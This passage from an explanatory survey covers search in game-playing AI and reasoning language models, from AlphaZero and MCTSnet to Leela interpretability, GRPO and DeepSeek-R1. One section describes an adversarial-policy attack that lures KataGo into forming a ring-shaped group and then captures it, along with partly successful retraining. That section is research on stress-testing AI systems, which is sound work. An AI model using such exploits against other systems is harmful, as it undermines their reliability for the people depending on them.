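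More search did not make up for what the networks had failed to learn. Hamrick and colleagues also tested trained agents on unfamiliar mazes. With a good enough model of the environment, search compensated for small differences from the training mazes, but search alone did not produce strong performance in new conditions. In most of these tasks, the programmed search helped more by producing training targets than by choosing actions during play, so faults in those targets do more harm.

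In chess, researchers have trained networks to play without a tree search. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one in 2024, a transformer with 270 million parameters. It estimates the value of the position after each legal move, and a short program picks the move with the best estimate, so a fixed procedure remains but looks only one move ahead. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, report that this player earned a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on the website Lichess, but 2299 in a tournament of chess programs. If two opponents in the same pool were that far apart, the stronger one would be expected to score about 97%. Miłosz and colleagues therefore say that the best networks of this kind reach human master strength, and they avoid the word "grandmaster", noting that nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls.

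These networks have not yet confirmed Gwern's bet that a large enough network could play as well without search as MuZero does with it. The best chess programs still search, and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) found in repeated chess experiments that adding search still strengthens a trained network. Much of the skill of the networks that play without search also comes from search, because each learned by imitating a stronger but slower program that searches.

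Leela Chess Zero's network learned from the visit counts of an AlphaZero-style search. Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why this prepares it poorly for playing without search. Visit counts are only a noisy guide to the move most likely to win in that setting. The training positions also come from games played with search, while the network alone plays worse and reaches different positions.

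This network then trained further through self-play without search, with rewards based on game results. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength was the same or slightly higher. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in games. The successful training mostly promoted winning moves that the network already ranked second or third. It recovered no solutions that the original network had given a probability below about 5%. The network no longer used search, but the moves it could find still depended on what it had learned from the earlier search.

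### Training for the score

AlphaZero's loss measures how well the system plays only indirectly. Training adjusts the network to predict game results and match the search's visit counts, on the assumption that the network and search combined will then play well. A more direct method would adjust the weights to raise the whole system's score, but the gradient cannot pass through the search.

In *AlphaZeroES*, Martin and Sandholm (2024) avoided the gradient by using evolution strategies, which need only the final score. The program adds a small random number to every weight and plays, then subtracts the same numbers from the original weights and plays again. Training moves the weights toward the higher-scoring version by an amount proportional to the difference in scores. Averaging over many such pairs estimates how the expected score changes with the weights, without calculating how the search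 works inside.

Martin and Sandholm compared training for the score with AlphaZero's usual training, which minimises errors in predicting the result and the visit counts. They kept the network's design and the search unchanged. The single-player tasks included Sokoban and a navigation task in which an agent has 50 steps to reach as many of 20 targets as it can on a 10×10 grid. Training for the score outperformed the usual training in multiple tasks. In navigation, it made the network more useful to the search without noticeably reducing the prediction errors.

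In these tasks, the programmer's choice of loss kept the system from playing as well as its search allowed. The experiments used small networks and only eight simulations per move, and included no games with an opponent. Evolution strategies may be harder to use with networks as large as those for chess or Go, because the method must estimate the effects of many more weights from noisy scores.

### Strong play that falls short of perfect play

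Researchers can check every move a program makes in a game that has an exact solution. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, two players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. The player left with the poisoned corner square loses. Exact solvers identified the best moves in both games.

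Kong and colleagues also trained versions with an extra loss that rewarded the network for giving high probability to the solver's moves. The search, the self-play and the targets for the value estimate stayed the same. Each full-game entry in the table comes from 60 self-play games across three training runs.

| Game and training | Moves that matched the solver | Games without a mistake | Matches in randomly generated positions |
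|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, self-play | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 58.9% |
| Connect Four, with solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 76.8% |
| Chomp 9×10, self-play | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 50.0% |
| Chomp 9×10, with solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11, self-play | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 40.0% |
| Chomp 10×11, with solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 82.9% |

The programs trained by self-play alone usually made their first mistake within the first moves. In Chomp they played much better near the end, when few squares remained. They also played perfectly in sample games on square boards, where the first player can win with a simple strategy of taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then mirroring the opponent's moves. Other rectangular boards don't have this symmetry. Showing the network the last few positions as well as the current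 one did not help.

The improvement on rectangular Chomp boards shows that the network could represent much better play than it had learned from its own search. However, its play was still not perfect everywhere. On the 10×11 board, the program with the extra loss made no mistakes in full games from the usual start but missed the solver's moves in about a sixth of the random positions. It may have learned little about positions that perfect play never reaches.

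Kong and colleagues suggest that errors in self-play corrupt the training targets. A player in a lost position may still win because the opponent makes a mistake, and training then teaches the network that the position is good. In Connect Four with ordinary training, this happened in 117 of 814 lost positions, or 14.4%. The rate was 17.4% with the extra loss term, so the solver's moves improved play without removing this source of error. The experiments don't isolate the cause, because they didn't vary the number of simulations or the design of the network. A larger search might have produced better targets without a solver.

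### Encircling groups in Go

In full-sized Go, where no exact solution exists, researchers looked for a program's mistakes by training an opponent to exploit them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes such an attack on KataGo, a strong open-source program that combines a network with MCTS. A player captures a group of stones in Go by filling all the empty points next to it. The attack leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group, then captures the group while KataGo fails to defend it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

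The attacking program could beat KataGo even when KataGo made ten million visits per move, more than ten thousand times as many simulations as AlphaZero used per move in training. Silver and colleagues' argument for averaging suggests why the extra search did not remove the weakness. Suppose a search averages the network's estimates for 100 positions, each wrong by 0.3. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the average is typically wrong by about 0.03. But if the network overrates all 100 positions because the same doomed ring appears in each, the average is still wrong by 0.3, however many such positions the search adds. To correct the error, the search would have to follow the moves as far as the capture, but the network's probabilities may direct it elsewhere.

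KataGo's developers tried to fix the network by adding games with these attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained versions by training new attackers. One won 65% of its games against a version from December 2023 that made 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024, the developers added positions from that attacker to the training data. Another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, still won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024 at 65,536 visits per move. Because the attackers and KataGo versions differ, comparing these win rates does not show the effect of extra search. Both are lower than the original attack's win rates before retraining, which suggests that retraining made the attack harder.

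The fault most likely comes from the network's misjudgement of rings of stones. People find these positions easy to judge, and new training data reduced the weakness without any change to the search rules. The search also contributes because it examines only selected moves, whereas an exhaustive search would find the capture. Self-play may also have hidden the mistake. When both sides misjudge the same ring, neither exploits it, so the results of their games do little to correct the estimate. Later attacks succeeded with rings of a different shape, so retraining seems to have taught the network to handle particular examples but not a general rule for when a ring is in danger.

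## Networks that learn to search

AlphaZero and MuZero learned the estimates that guide their search, but people wrote the search itself. Some researchers have since given a network the outline of a tree search and let training fill in the rules. Others have trained a network without any built-in search and then examined whether it learned to look ahead. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable.

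### A tree search with trainable rules

*Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) replaced the rules of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) with small neural networks. Ordinary MCTS keeps visit counts and averages for each position in the tree, while an MCTSnet stores a list of 128 numbers whose meaning is learned in training.

| Step | Ordinary MCTS | MCTSnet |
|---|---|---|
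| Choose a path through the tree | A formula combines average results and visits | A network turns a position's numbers into a probability for each move |
| Evaluate a new position | A roll-out or value network estimates the result | A network produces the position's first list of numbers |
| Pass the result back | The program updates an average | A network revises each earlier position's numbers |
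| Pick the real move | The program takes the most visited move | A network reads the current position's numbers |

The outline of the search stays fixed. Each simulation starts from the current position and adds one position to the tree. People also set the number of simulations and supply the true rules of the game.

The trained backup rule has the form

new h = h + g × f,

where h is a position's list of numbers, f is a proposed change and g is a number between 0 and 1. An average gives every visit the same weight, whereas g lets the network ignore what it found in an unhelpful branch. Guez and colleagues first tried a plain network without g, but it became numerically unstable in searches of more than 25 simulations.

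MCTSnet learned by imitating an ordinary MCTS program that ran about 2,000 simulations per move and solved about 92% of the 250,000 training levels. The loss was high when MCTSnet gave a low probability to the move that program chose.

For any given tree, the gradient reaches the networks that evaluate positions, pass results back and pick the real move, because their outputs vary smoothly with their weights. It does not reach the network that chooses the path. That network may give left a probability of 0.6 and right 0.4, but the simulation has to go one way, and as with any branch in a program, the gradient contains no information about the other way.

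Guez and colleagues therefore trained the path choices with REINFORCE, a standard method that samples choices and adjusts their probabilities according to the result. Its estimates are correct on average but very noisy, because a search with 25 simulations makes dozens or hundreds of choices, and one final score does not show which of them helped.

MCTSnet can propose a move after any simulation, so the program can compute the loss at each stage and use these losses to reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose the loss is 2.0 after the first simulation, 0.5 after the second and 0.6 after the third. Plain REINFORCE gives the choices in all three simulations the same credit, based on the final 0.6. The improved method credits the choices in each simulation with the fall in loss from just before that simulation to the end of the search. The second simulation gets 1.4 (2.0 minus 0.6)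 and the third gets −0.1 (0.5 minus 0.6). The gradient estimate is still correct on average, because a choice cannot affect losses that came before it.

They also discounted later changes in the loss, since a simulation's effect on much later improvements is hard to distinguish from chance. With a discount of 0.5, the second simulation's credit becomes 1.5 − 0.05 = 1.45. Discounting makes the gradient estimate slightly wrong on average, but it produced a better search than training without it.

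The tests used 10×10 levels with four boxes. With 25 simulations per move, MCTSnet solved 84% of levels. Ordinary MCTS with a trained value network solved about 30% and needed about 20 times as many simulations to match MCTSnet. A stronger version of ordinary MCTS, which also had a trained policy network and a selection rule like AlphaGo's, solved about 65% with 25 simulations.

A control experiment replaced the simulator with a sham one that always returned the same position and no reward. This version could do as much computation as MCTSnet but solved fewer levels, so MCTSnet was using information from the positions it simulated. Another version chose its paths at random and still did reasonably well, so much of the benefit came from learning what to record and how to pass it back. Learning where to look improved the results further. All the experiments used small searches in Sokoban, so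 they don't show whether the learned rules would help in another game.

### An agent that chooses its own simulations

MCTSnet's programmers made it return to the current position after every new position it reaches. *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) lets the agent decide when to return. The agent has a world model, a network that predicts the result of a move. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imaginary steps. At each step it picks a move, receives the predicted result and either continues from there or returns to the current position. The program forces a return after five moves because predictions may become inaccurate further ahead.

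Reinforcement learning trains the imaginary and real choices together. Imaginary steps earn no reward themselves, so they increase the total reward only if they lead to better real moves. The training method adjusts the probabilities of sampled choices, as REINFORCE does, and needs no gradient through the world model.

The agent also gets much hand-designed help. The program gives it a summary of the search so far, with the number of visits, average result and best result for each move. A network trained alongside the agent supplies suggested moves and value estimates. When Chung and colleagues removed most of the summary, the agent learned more slowly and ended up slightly worse. Removing only the agent's memory made no notable difference, but removing the memory and most of the summary together stopped it from learning to plan. It also failed to learn without the suggested moves and value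 estimates.

After 50 million steps of training on Sokoban, Thinker solved 95% of levels. The same reinforcement learning method without imaginary steps solved 57%, and MuZero solved 21% in the earlier experiments by Hamrick and colleagues. Researchers usually train on Sokoban for at least 500 million steps, so the comparison mainly shows how fast each method learns.

To compare the agent with handcrafted search more directly, Chung and colleagues ran MCTS on the world model the agent had learned. MCTS needed 1,280 simulations per move to match the agent's performance with a stage of 20 steps. They expect the gap would have been larger if MCTS had also had to train the model, because MCTS needs so many simulations to play Sokoban well.

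The agent searched differently from MCTS. It often returned to the current position after imagining a bad outcome, such as a stuck box, and otherwise tended to continue along the same line. Its real moves followed the best imagined result more closely than the average result or the number of visits. The summary contained all three numbers, so training could move the agent away from the usual MCTS rule of playing the most visited move.

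Chung and colleagues also trained agents on 57 Atari games, on a scale where 100% represents human performance. The median score was 261% with imaginary steps and 102% without them, although LASER, a method without a world model, reached 431%. The researchers did not compare Thinker with a handcrafted search on these games. Imaginary steps helped little where a single action has little effect, because almost nothing changes within five moves. They also lengthened a Sokoban training run from one day to about seven. The number of imaginary steps is fixed, so the agent cannot take more of them when a position is hard.

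### Learning what to search over

An agent that plans one small action at a time could look further ahead if each step of its search represented several actions. In *AI planning in the imagination*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) tried to make this possible with PiZero, which keeps the usual MCTS rules but learns the states and actions that make up the tree. One network turns the agent's observation and memory into an abstract state. MCTS then searches over four abstract actions, using a learned model to predict where each leads. Another network turns the result of the search into a real action.

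MuZero also searches over learned states, but it trains those states to predict real rewards and values, and it searches using the game's own moves. PiZero has neither restriction. One of its abstract actions could mean "go to that coin", even if getting there takes six moves. Martin and Sandholm trained all the networks with evolution strategies, the method they later used in AlphaZeroES.

The search budget was ten simulations, and each method had equal running time. PiZero outscored AlphaZero at finding short routes between ten cities, at Sokoban and at collecting coins on an 8×8 grid, although only AlphaZero had access to a simulator of the task. The Sokoban score counted boxes on targets after 50 moves, so it cannot be compared with the percentages of solved levels above.

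The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PiZero's learned search space, because PiZero also used a training method that directly optimized the score. AlphaZeroES showed that this training method can improve results even when the search is unchanged. We also can't tell from higher scores whether the abstract actions came to represent sequences of real moves.

### Sokoban networks with no search

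In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez and other colleagues built a recurrent network with no simulator or search tree. Its internal state is a grid that matches the board, with a set of numbers for each square. In DRC(3,3), the version that later researchers have studied most, three layers run three times before every move. People chose the number of layers and repetitions, and reinforcement learning trained the weights.

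DRC(3,3) solved 93% of levels after 50 million steps, almost as many as Thinker. Chung and colleagues think its design suits Sokoban particularly well. Results on five Atari games support this view. DRC(3,3) clearly beat similar networks without a grid on two of the games and did about as well as them on the other three.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a network benefits from extra computation before it moves. They made it wait for several steps at the start of a level while it kept computing. The board doesn't change during this wait, so any improvement must come from the extra computation. Eight waiting steps run the three layers 24 more times. Waiting began to help within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network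 had learned to solve the medium levels without waiting.

These networks may do better with extra time because they plan, or because they repeatedly apply complex learned heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing a move. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ask which explanation is right. To tell the difference, researchers have to look at what the networks compute.

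Studies of networks that learn to search mainly use three techniques. Probing trains a small classifier to read a fact, such as a future move, from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Activation patching replaces some of these numbers with those from a slightly different input and measures how the output changes. Ablation sets part of the computation to zero to see whether the output depends on it. A successful probe shows that information is present, while patching and ablation test whether the network uses it.

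*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that parts of DRC(3,3)'s state directly represent how strongly the player or a box tends to move in a given direction. The state has numbers for every square, so these tendencies can describe a route across the board. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that studies of planning in Sokoban networks have also shown that the mechanisms they found affect the output. This is good evidence of a learned plan, but a plan made of directions on a grid may be of little use for problems without a grid.

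### Future moves inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero (Leela), with the tree search removed. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, so researchers can change what it has computed about one square and leave the rest alone.

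The researchers selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solved but a smaller version of it did not. Each has a single winning first move and a best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, the rook's later move to h4 should be represented somewhere inside the network.

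For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the numbers it had computed for one square, at one layer, with those from the changed position.

The square where the third move lands, h4 in the example, was unusually important in the middle layers. Patching it at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, patching the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

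Ablation revealed part of the route this information takes. In layer 12, one attention head (a unit that moves information between squares) often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. Setting the weight for this pair to zero had a much larger effect than setting all the others to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%.

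A probe could also identify the best third move in 92% of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles in which Leela was likely to look ahead, and they do not claim that it does so in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines. A probe was less accurate for more distant moves, but even for the seventh move, the player's fourth, it was still more accurate than on a network with random weights. The attention head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move. It responded to similar patterns of squares for moves one to three and moves three to five, so the network seems to have learned a mechanism it can apply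 at different distances.

A search has to compare alternatives, and Leela could follow one line without doing so. Cruz therefore selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. One would expect this if the network weighs the later consequences of both moves.

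These experiments show that Leela represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one, but not that it has learned a general search that would carry over to new problems. Some of the heads that seem to work out the consequences of a move follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves, and some respond differently depending on whether a line ends in checkmate. Cruz says his results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules. The evidence of look-ahead becomes weak by the seventh move, which fits the argument that a network of fixed size would favour short searches of a few promising lines.

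### When the network overrides its own look-ahead

Even when Leela's look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela would choose at each layer if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. In nearly half of the forgotten puzzles, the best line ended in checkmate.

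The earlier tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination was again unusually important, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The look-ahead seemed to be working, so something else had to be changing the answer.

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. Later layers also put more weight on safety, such as protecting the king. To test whether this caused the mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activations at a late layer so that the opponent's threats had less influence on its moves. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. A preference for safety therefore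 seems to cause many of the errors, but it also helps in some positions. The experiment used a single network and did not identify exactly how the late layers produce the preference.

The mistakes could also have come from bad training targets, as in the example with three moves and two simulations. To check, Sandmann and colleagues took the forgotten puzzles and ran the same search on them that was used in training. On average, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. Training on these positions would have taught the network the right answer, but they probably never came up in training. The network seems to have learned a preference that suits ordinary games and applied it where a sacrifice wins.

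Given enough simulations, the programmed search in the full Leela engine corrects this error and finds the winning moves in forgotten puzzles. It needs fewer simulations if it takes its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer, before the final layer has reduced the correct move's probability. But in puzzles that the network already solves, the search does better with the final layer's probabilities.

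## Language models that search in their own text

AlphaZero searches by rules that training never changes, and a chess network such as Leela's has to fit its look-ahead into a fixed number of layers. A language model can instead search in its chain of thought, where it can write down a candidate solution, check it, reject it and try something else. The probability of each token it writes depends on its weights, so training can change when it checks its work, how often it backtracks and when it stops.

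A programmer has to edit AlphaZero's code to make it abandon a poor line of play earlier. A language model can learn to abandon a poor line of reasoning earlier, because gradient training can raise the probability that it writes words like "that fails, so try" sooner. Writing more text also lets the model perform more successive steps than its fixed stack of layers allows in one pass, as the theorems on chain of thought show. A short program still has to pick each token, add it to the text and run the network again, until the model writes an end marker or reaches a length limit.

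A search that a language model writes out as text is less dependable than one run by a program. A tree-search program stores each position and can return to it exactly, while a language model has to recover an earlier position from its own text and can make mistakes. Its abandoned attempts also take up room in the context window.

### One update on a trace that backtracks

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) introduced the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models and describes the update rule used to train them. The rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

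Suppose the task is to make 13 from the numbers 2, 3 and 7, using each once, and the model writes four traces. All four begin with 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 7 = 12. Three end there, with 12 as the answer. The fourth continues, "Too low, go back. 2 × 3 = 6, and 6 + 7 = 13." A checker gives the fourth trace a reward of 1 and the others 0.

GRPO turns each reward r into an advantage,

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

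where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Here they are 0.25 and 0.43, so the successful trace has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one −0.58. The update then changes the weights to raise the group's average of

A × log(probability of the trace).

A trace's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so every token in a trace gets the same advantage. The false start appears once with an advantage of 1.73 and three times with −0.58, which cancel out. The update therefore acts only on the tokens after the 12, where the traces differ.

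Suppose the model goes back at that point with probability 25% and stops with probability 75%, and the raw scores behind these probabilities are the only parameters. The gradient is 0.43 for going back and −0.43 for stopping. A step size of 0.1 raises the probability of going back from 25% to 26.7%. In a real model, the same weights affect many other texts, so backtracking may also become more likely after failed attempts at other problems. GRPO also caps how much a change in a trace's probability counts and penalizes divergence from a reference copy of the model.

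The update favoured backtracking only because a correct answer followed it. For the same reason, GRPO can reinforce useless steps. If the false start had appeared only in the fourth trace, it would have received the same advantage as the correction. In *Eric Jang*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, host Dwarkesh Patel contrasts this with training from a tree search. AlphaGo's search supplies a better target for every move, whereas a language model may get one score for a trace of more than 100,000 tokens.

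The update also needs at least one success. If all four traces had stopped at 12, every reward would have equalled the mean, and the update would not have raised the probability of any trace relative to the others.

### Models trained on traces of programmed search

Two projects from 2024 trained models to copy written searches, then tried to improve on those searches. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained a transformer called Searchformer on traces of A-star, a standard program for finding shortest solutions. A-star continues from the position with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance remaining. The traces recorded each position as A-star added it to its search tree or removed it.

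Lehnert and colleagues then had the model write several searches for each puzzle, kept those that were shorter and still ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model on them. After repeated rounds, it found optimal solutions to 93.7% of Sokoban puzzles it had not seen, using up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A-star program whose traces it was first trained on. Each step takes many tokens, and each token requires a run of the network, so fewer steps do not necessarily mean less computation.

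*Stream of Search*, by Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, used Countdown, the game in the example above, where the goal is to reach a target number from given numbers. It trained a model on text from several search programs, including their mistakes and dead ends. The model solved about half of the test problems, while a model trained only on the correct steps solved about a quarter. After further training on its own successes, the first model solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the search programs could solve.

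Both models improved on the search programs they copied, but AlphaZero's network cannot improve on its own tree search in this way. People still supplied the initial search methods and decided what counted as an improvement. Copying a search does not always work, and it failed in attempts to teach a model to solve cryptarithms.

### What DeepSeek's training produced

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a general language model with GRPO, without giving it any searches to copy. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. DeepSeek instructed it to reason before answering but did not specify how.

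The model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model increasingly checked its results, reconsidered earlier steps and explored alternatives. At one stage in training, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often while reconsidering.

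The paper presents one such passage as an "aha moment". The model squares both sides of an equation twice, breaks off, writes "wait" several times and starts again from the original equation. The part of the new attempt that the paper prints begins with the same squaring. A word like "wait" is therefore weak evidence of a new approach. The rise in accuracy is better evidence that the longer reasoning was useful.

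DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-R1 in several stages. The first stage used thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, partly because R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. R1's habits came partly from those examples, so R1-Zero is the clearer case of habits that came from rewards.

R1 also adjusts the length of its search. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. AlphaZero in training and Thinker searched for a fixed number of steps before every move, however obvious the move was. R1 learned when to stop, within a length limit that people set.

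Backtracking seems to help in a way that repeated independent attempts do not. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that usually answered without long reasoning, solved 9.3% of the AIME problems from 2024. Taking its most common answer from 64 attempts raised this only to 13.4%, while R1 reached 79.8% with single attempts. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to backtracking. The paper argues that independent attempts repeat the same errors because none can build on another.

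### Why tree search was hard to carry over

Before settling on this method, DeepSeek tried to train a language model with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), as AlphaZero does. It divided answers into marked steps and used the search to choose among continuations. A value model guided the search by estimating how promising each partial answer was. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found.

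*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why MCTS failed. First, text offers vastly more continuations than a chess position offers moves. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each step, but the search then tended to get stuck on locally good answers. Second, the value model was hard to train, so it did not improve from round to round as AlphaGo's had. The paper says that MCTS can still help when the model is in use, if the value model is trained beforehand, and that DeepSeek's failures do not prove the approach unworkable.

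Jang describes another problem with applying AlphaZero's selection formula to language models, which is that the formula relies on visit counts. In Go, the search returns to the same move many times, so the counts are informative. A language model will probably never write the same long step twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1, and the formula gives little guidance on where to search next. He expects some form of forward search to return in language models, though perhaps with different rules.

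*DeepSearch* (2025) built tree search into the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which then averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics benchmarks. The paper reports that this was the best result for a model of that size and took 5.7 times fewer processor hours. This suggests that DeepSeek's obstacles lay in how it set up the search, although one result with a small model doesn't show that the method would have worked at DeepSeek's scale.

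### First attempts and many attempts

Reinforcement learning could raise accuracy by creating new strategies or by making existing ones more likely. Researchers often try to tell these apart by comparing pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

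A model might solve an easy problem in 50% of attempts and a hard one in 5%. If training changes these rates to 95% and 0.5%, average pass@1 rises from 27.5% to about 48%. Both the original and trained models almost certainly solve the easy problem within 64 attempts, but the probability of solving the hard one falls from 96% to 27%. Average pass@64 therefore falls from 98% to 64%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that trained models did better than the base models they were trained from when each had few attempts at a problem, but worse when each had many. They concluded that training mainly made successful lines of reasoning more frequent, and that the base model could already produce them.

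Later work supports part of this. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning generally raised pass@k for small k, but that standard training did not preserve the base model's results for large k. Verma (2026) titles a chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand" in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few processors. Similarly, the chess network that trained further without search mostly promoted moves it already ranked highly.

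A high pass@k can overstate how well a base model reasons. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a given problem right on each attempt, and about a 23% chance of getting it right at least once in 256 attempts. Part of a base model's advantage at large k may therefore come from correct answers with faulty reasoning. Small tests are another source of error. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

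Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported a more favourable result in *ProRL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks. It outperformed its base model over a wide range of k, including on some tasks where the base model failed every attempt. The base model had already learned from R1's written reasoning, which gave it an unusually rich stock of strategies. Even so, the result is hard to explain as only a reordering of answers that the base model often gave.

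The loss at large k also depends on what the training rewards. GRPO gives no extra credit for solving a problem in a second way, so one successful method can crowd out the rest. Tuyls and colleagues added a bonus for novelty. They averaged the network's internal numbers over the tokens of each answer and gave a larger bonus to answers whose averages differed more from the others in the group. If three of four answers had the same average and the fourth a completely different one, the fourth would get about three times the bonus of each of the others. With this bonus, a model with 7 billion parameters needed 80 attempts to match the AIME result that ordinary GRPO reached with 256, and the loss at large k disappeared. The narrowing of a model's repertoire therefore comes from a common way of using reinforcement learning, which people can change.

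### Choosing a strategy and improving one

In most studies, nobody knows exactly which strategies the base model had before training. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled this in *Select and Improve* by using an artificial kind of arithmetic. Every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 11, so the only numbers are 0 to 10, and each number is written as an arbitrary symbol. The unfamiliar symbols make it harder for a model to rely on methods it has already learned.

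In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result, while in an inversion problem it gets the operations and the result and must find the starting number. Suppose an unknown number becomes 3 after adding 3 and then adding 1. The model can reason backward by undoing the operations one at a time: 3 − 1 = 2, then 2 − 3 = −1, which equals 10 modulo 11. It can also reason forward by writing the equation x + 4 = 3 and solving it. Either strategy works for either type of problem, but forward reasoning is easier for evaluation and backward reasoning is easier for inversion.

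Krishnamurthy and colleagues first trained copies of a small model on worked solutions with two to five operations. They trained some copies only on forward solutions, some only on backward ones, and some on an equal mixture assigned at random. They then trained all the copies with GRPO, either on problems of the same length or on harder ones with six to nine operations. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt at the harder problems.

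| Training | Backward only | Forward only | Both strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions alone | 24.5% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Then GRPO on 2–5 operations | 18.4% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| Then GRPO on 6–9 operations | 50.8% | 58.3% | 95.7% |

The models that knew both strategies learned within about 40 training steps to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this "strategy selection", and it accounted for most of the gain. Models that knew only one strategy could not make up for lacking the other. Those that reasoned only backward stayed at about 12% on evaluation problems, however long they trained.

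The same backward-only models improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems. They had only one strategy, so they must have become better at using it. This improvement took longer than selection and appeared only when GRPO used problems harder than those in the worked solutions. Training on problems of the original length slightly reduced accuracy in the models with one strategy.

Selection can also explain why a habit spreads. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues used evaluations for 75% or 90% of the training problems, the share of forward reasoning rose to match. From the text alone, an observer might have thought that training had created a preference for forward reasoning. The growth of "wait" in R1-Zero could have a similar cause, since work cited by Krishnamurthy and colleagues found "aha moments" in base models before any reinforcement learning.

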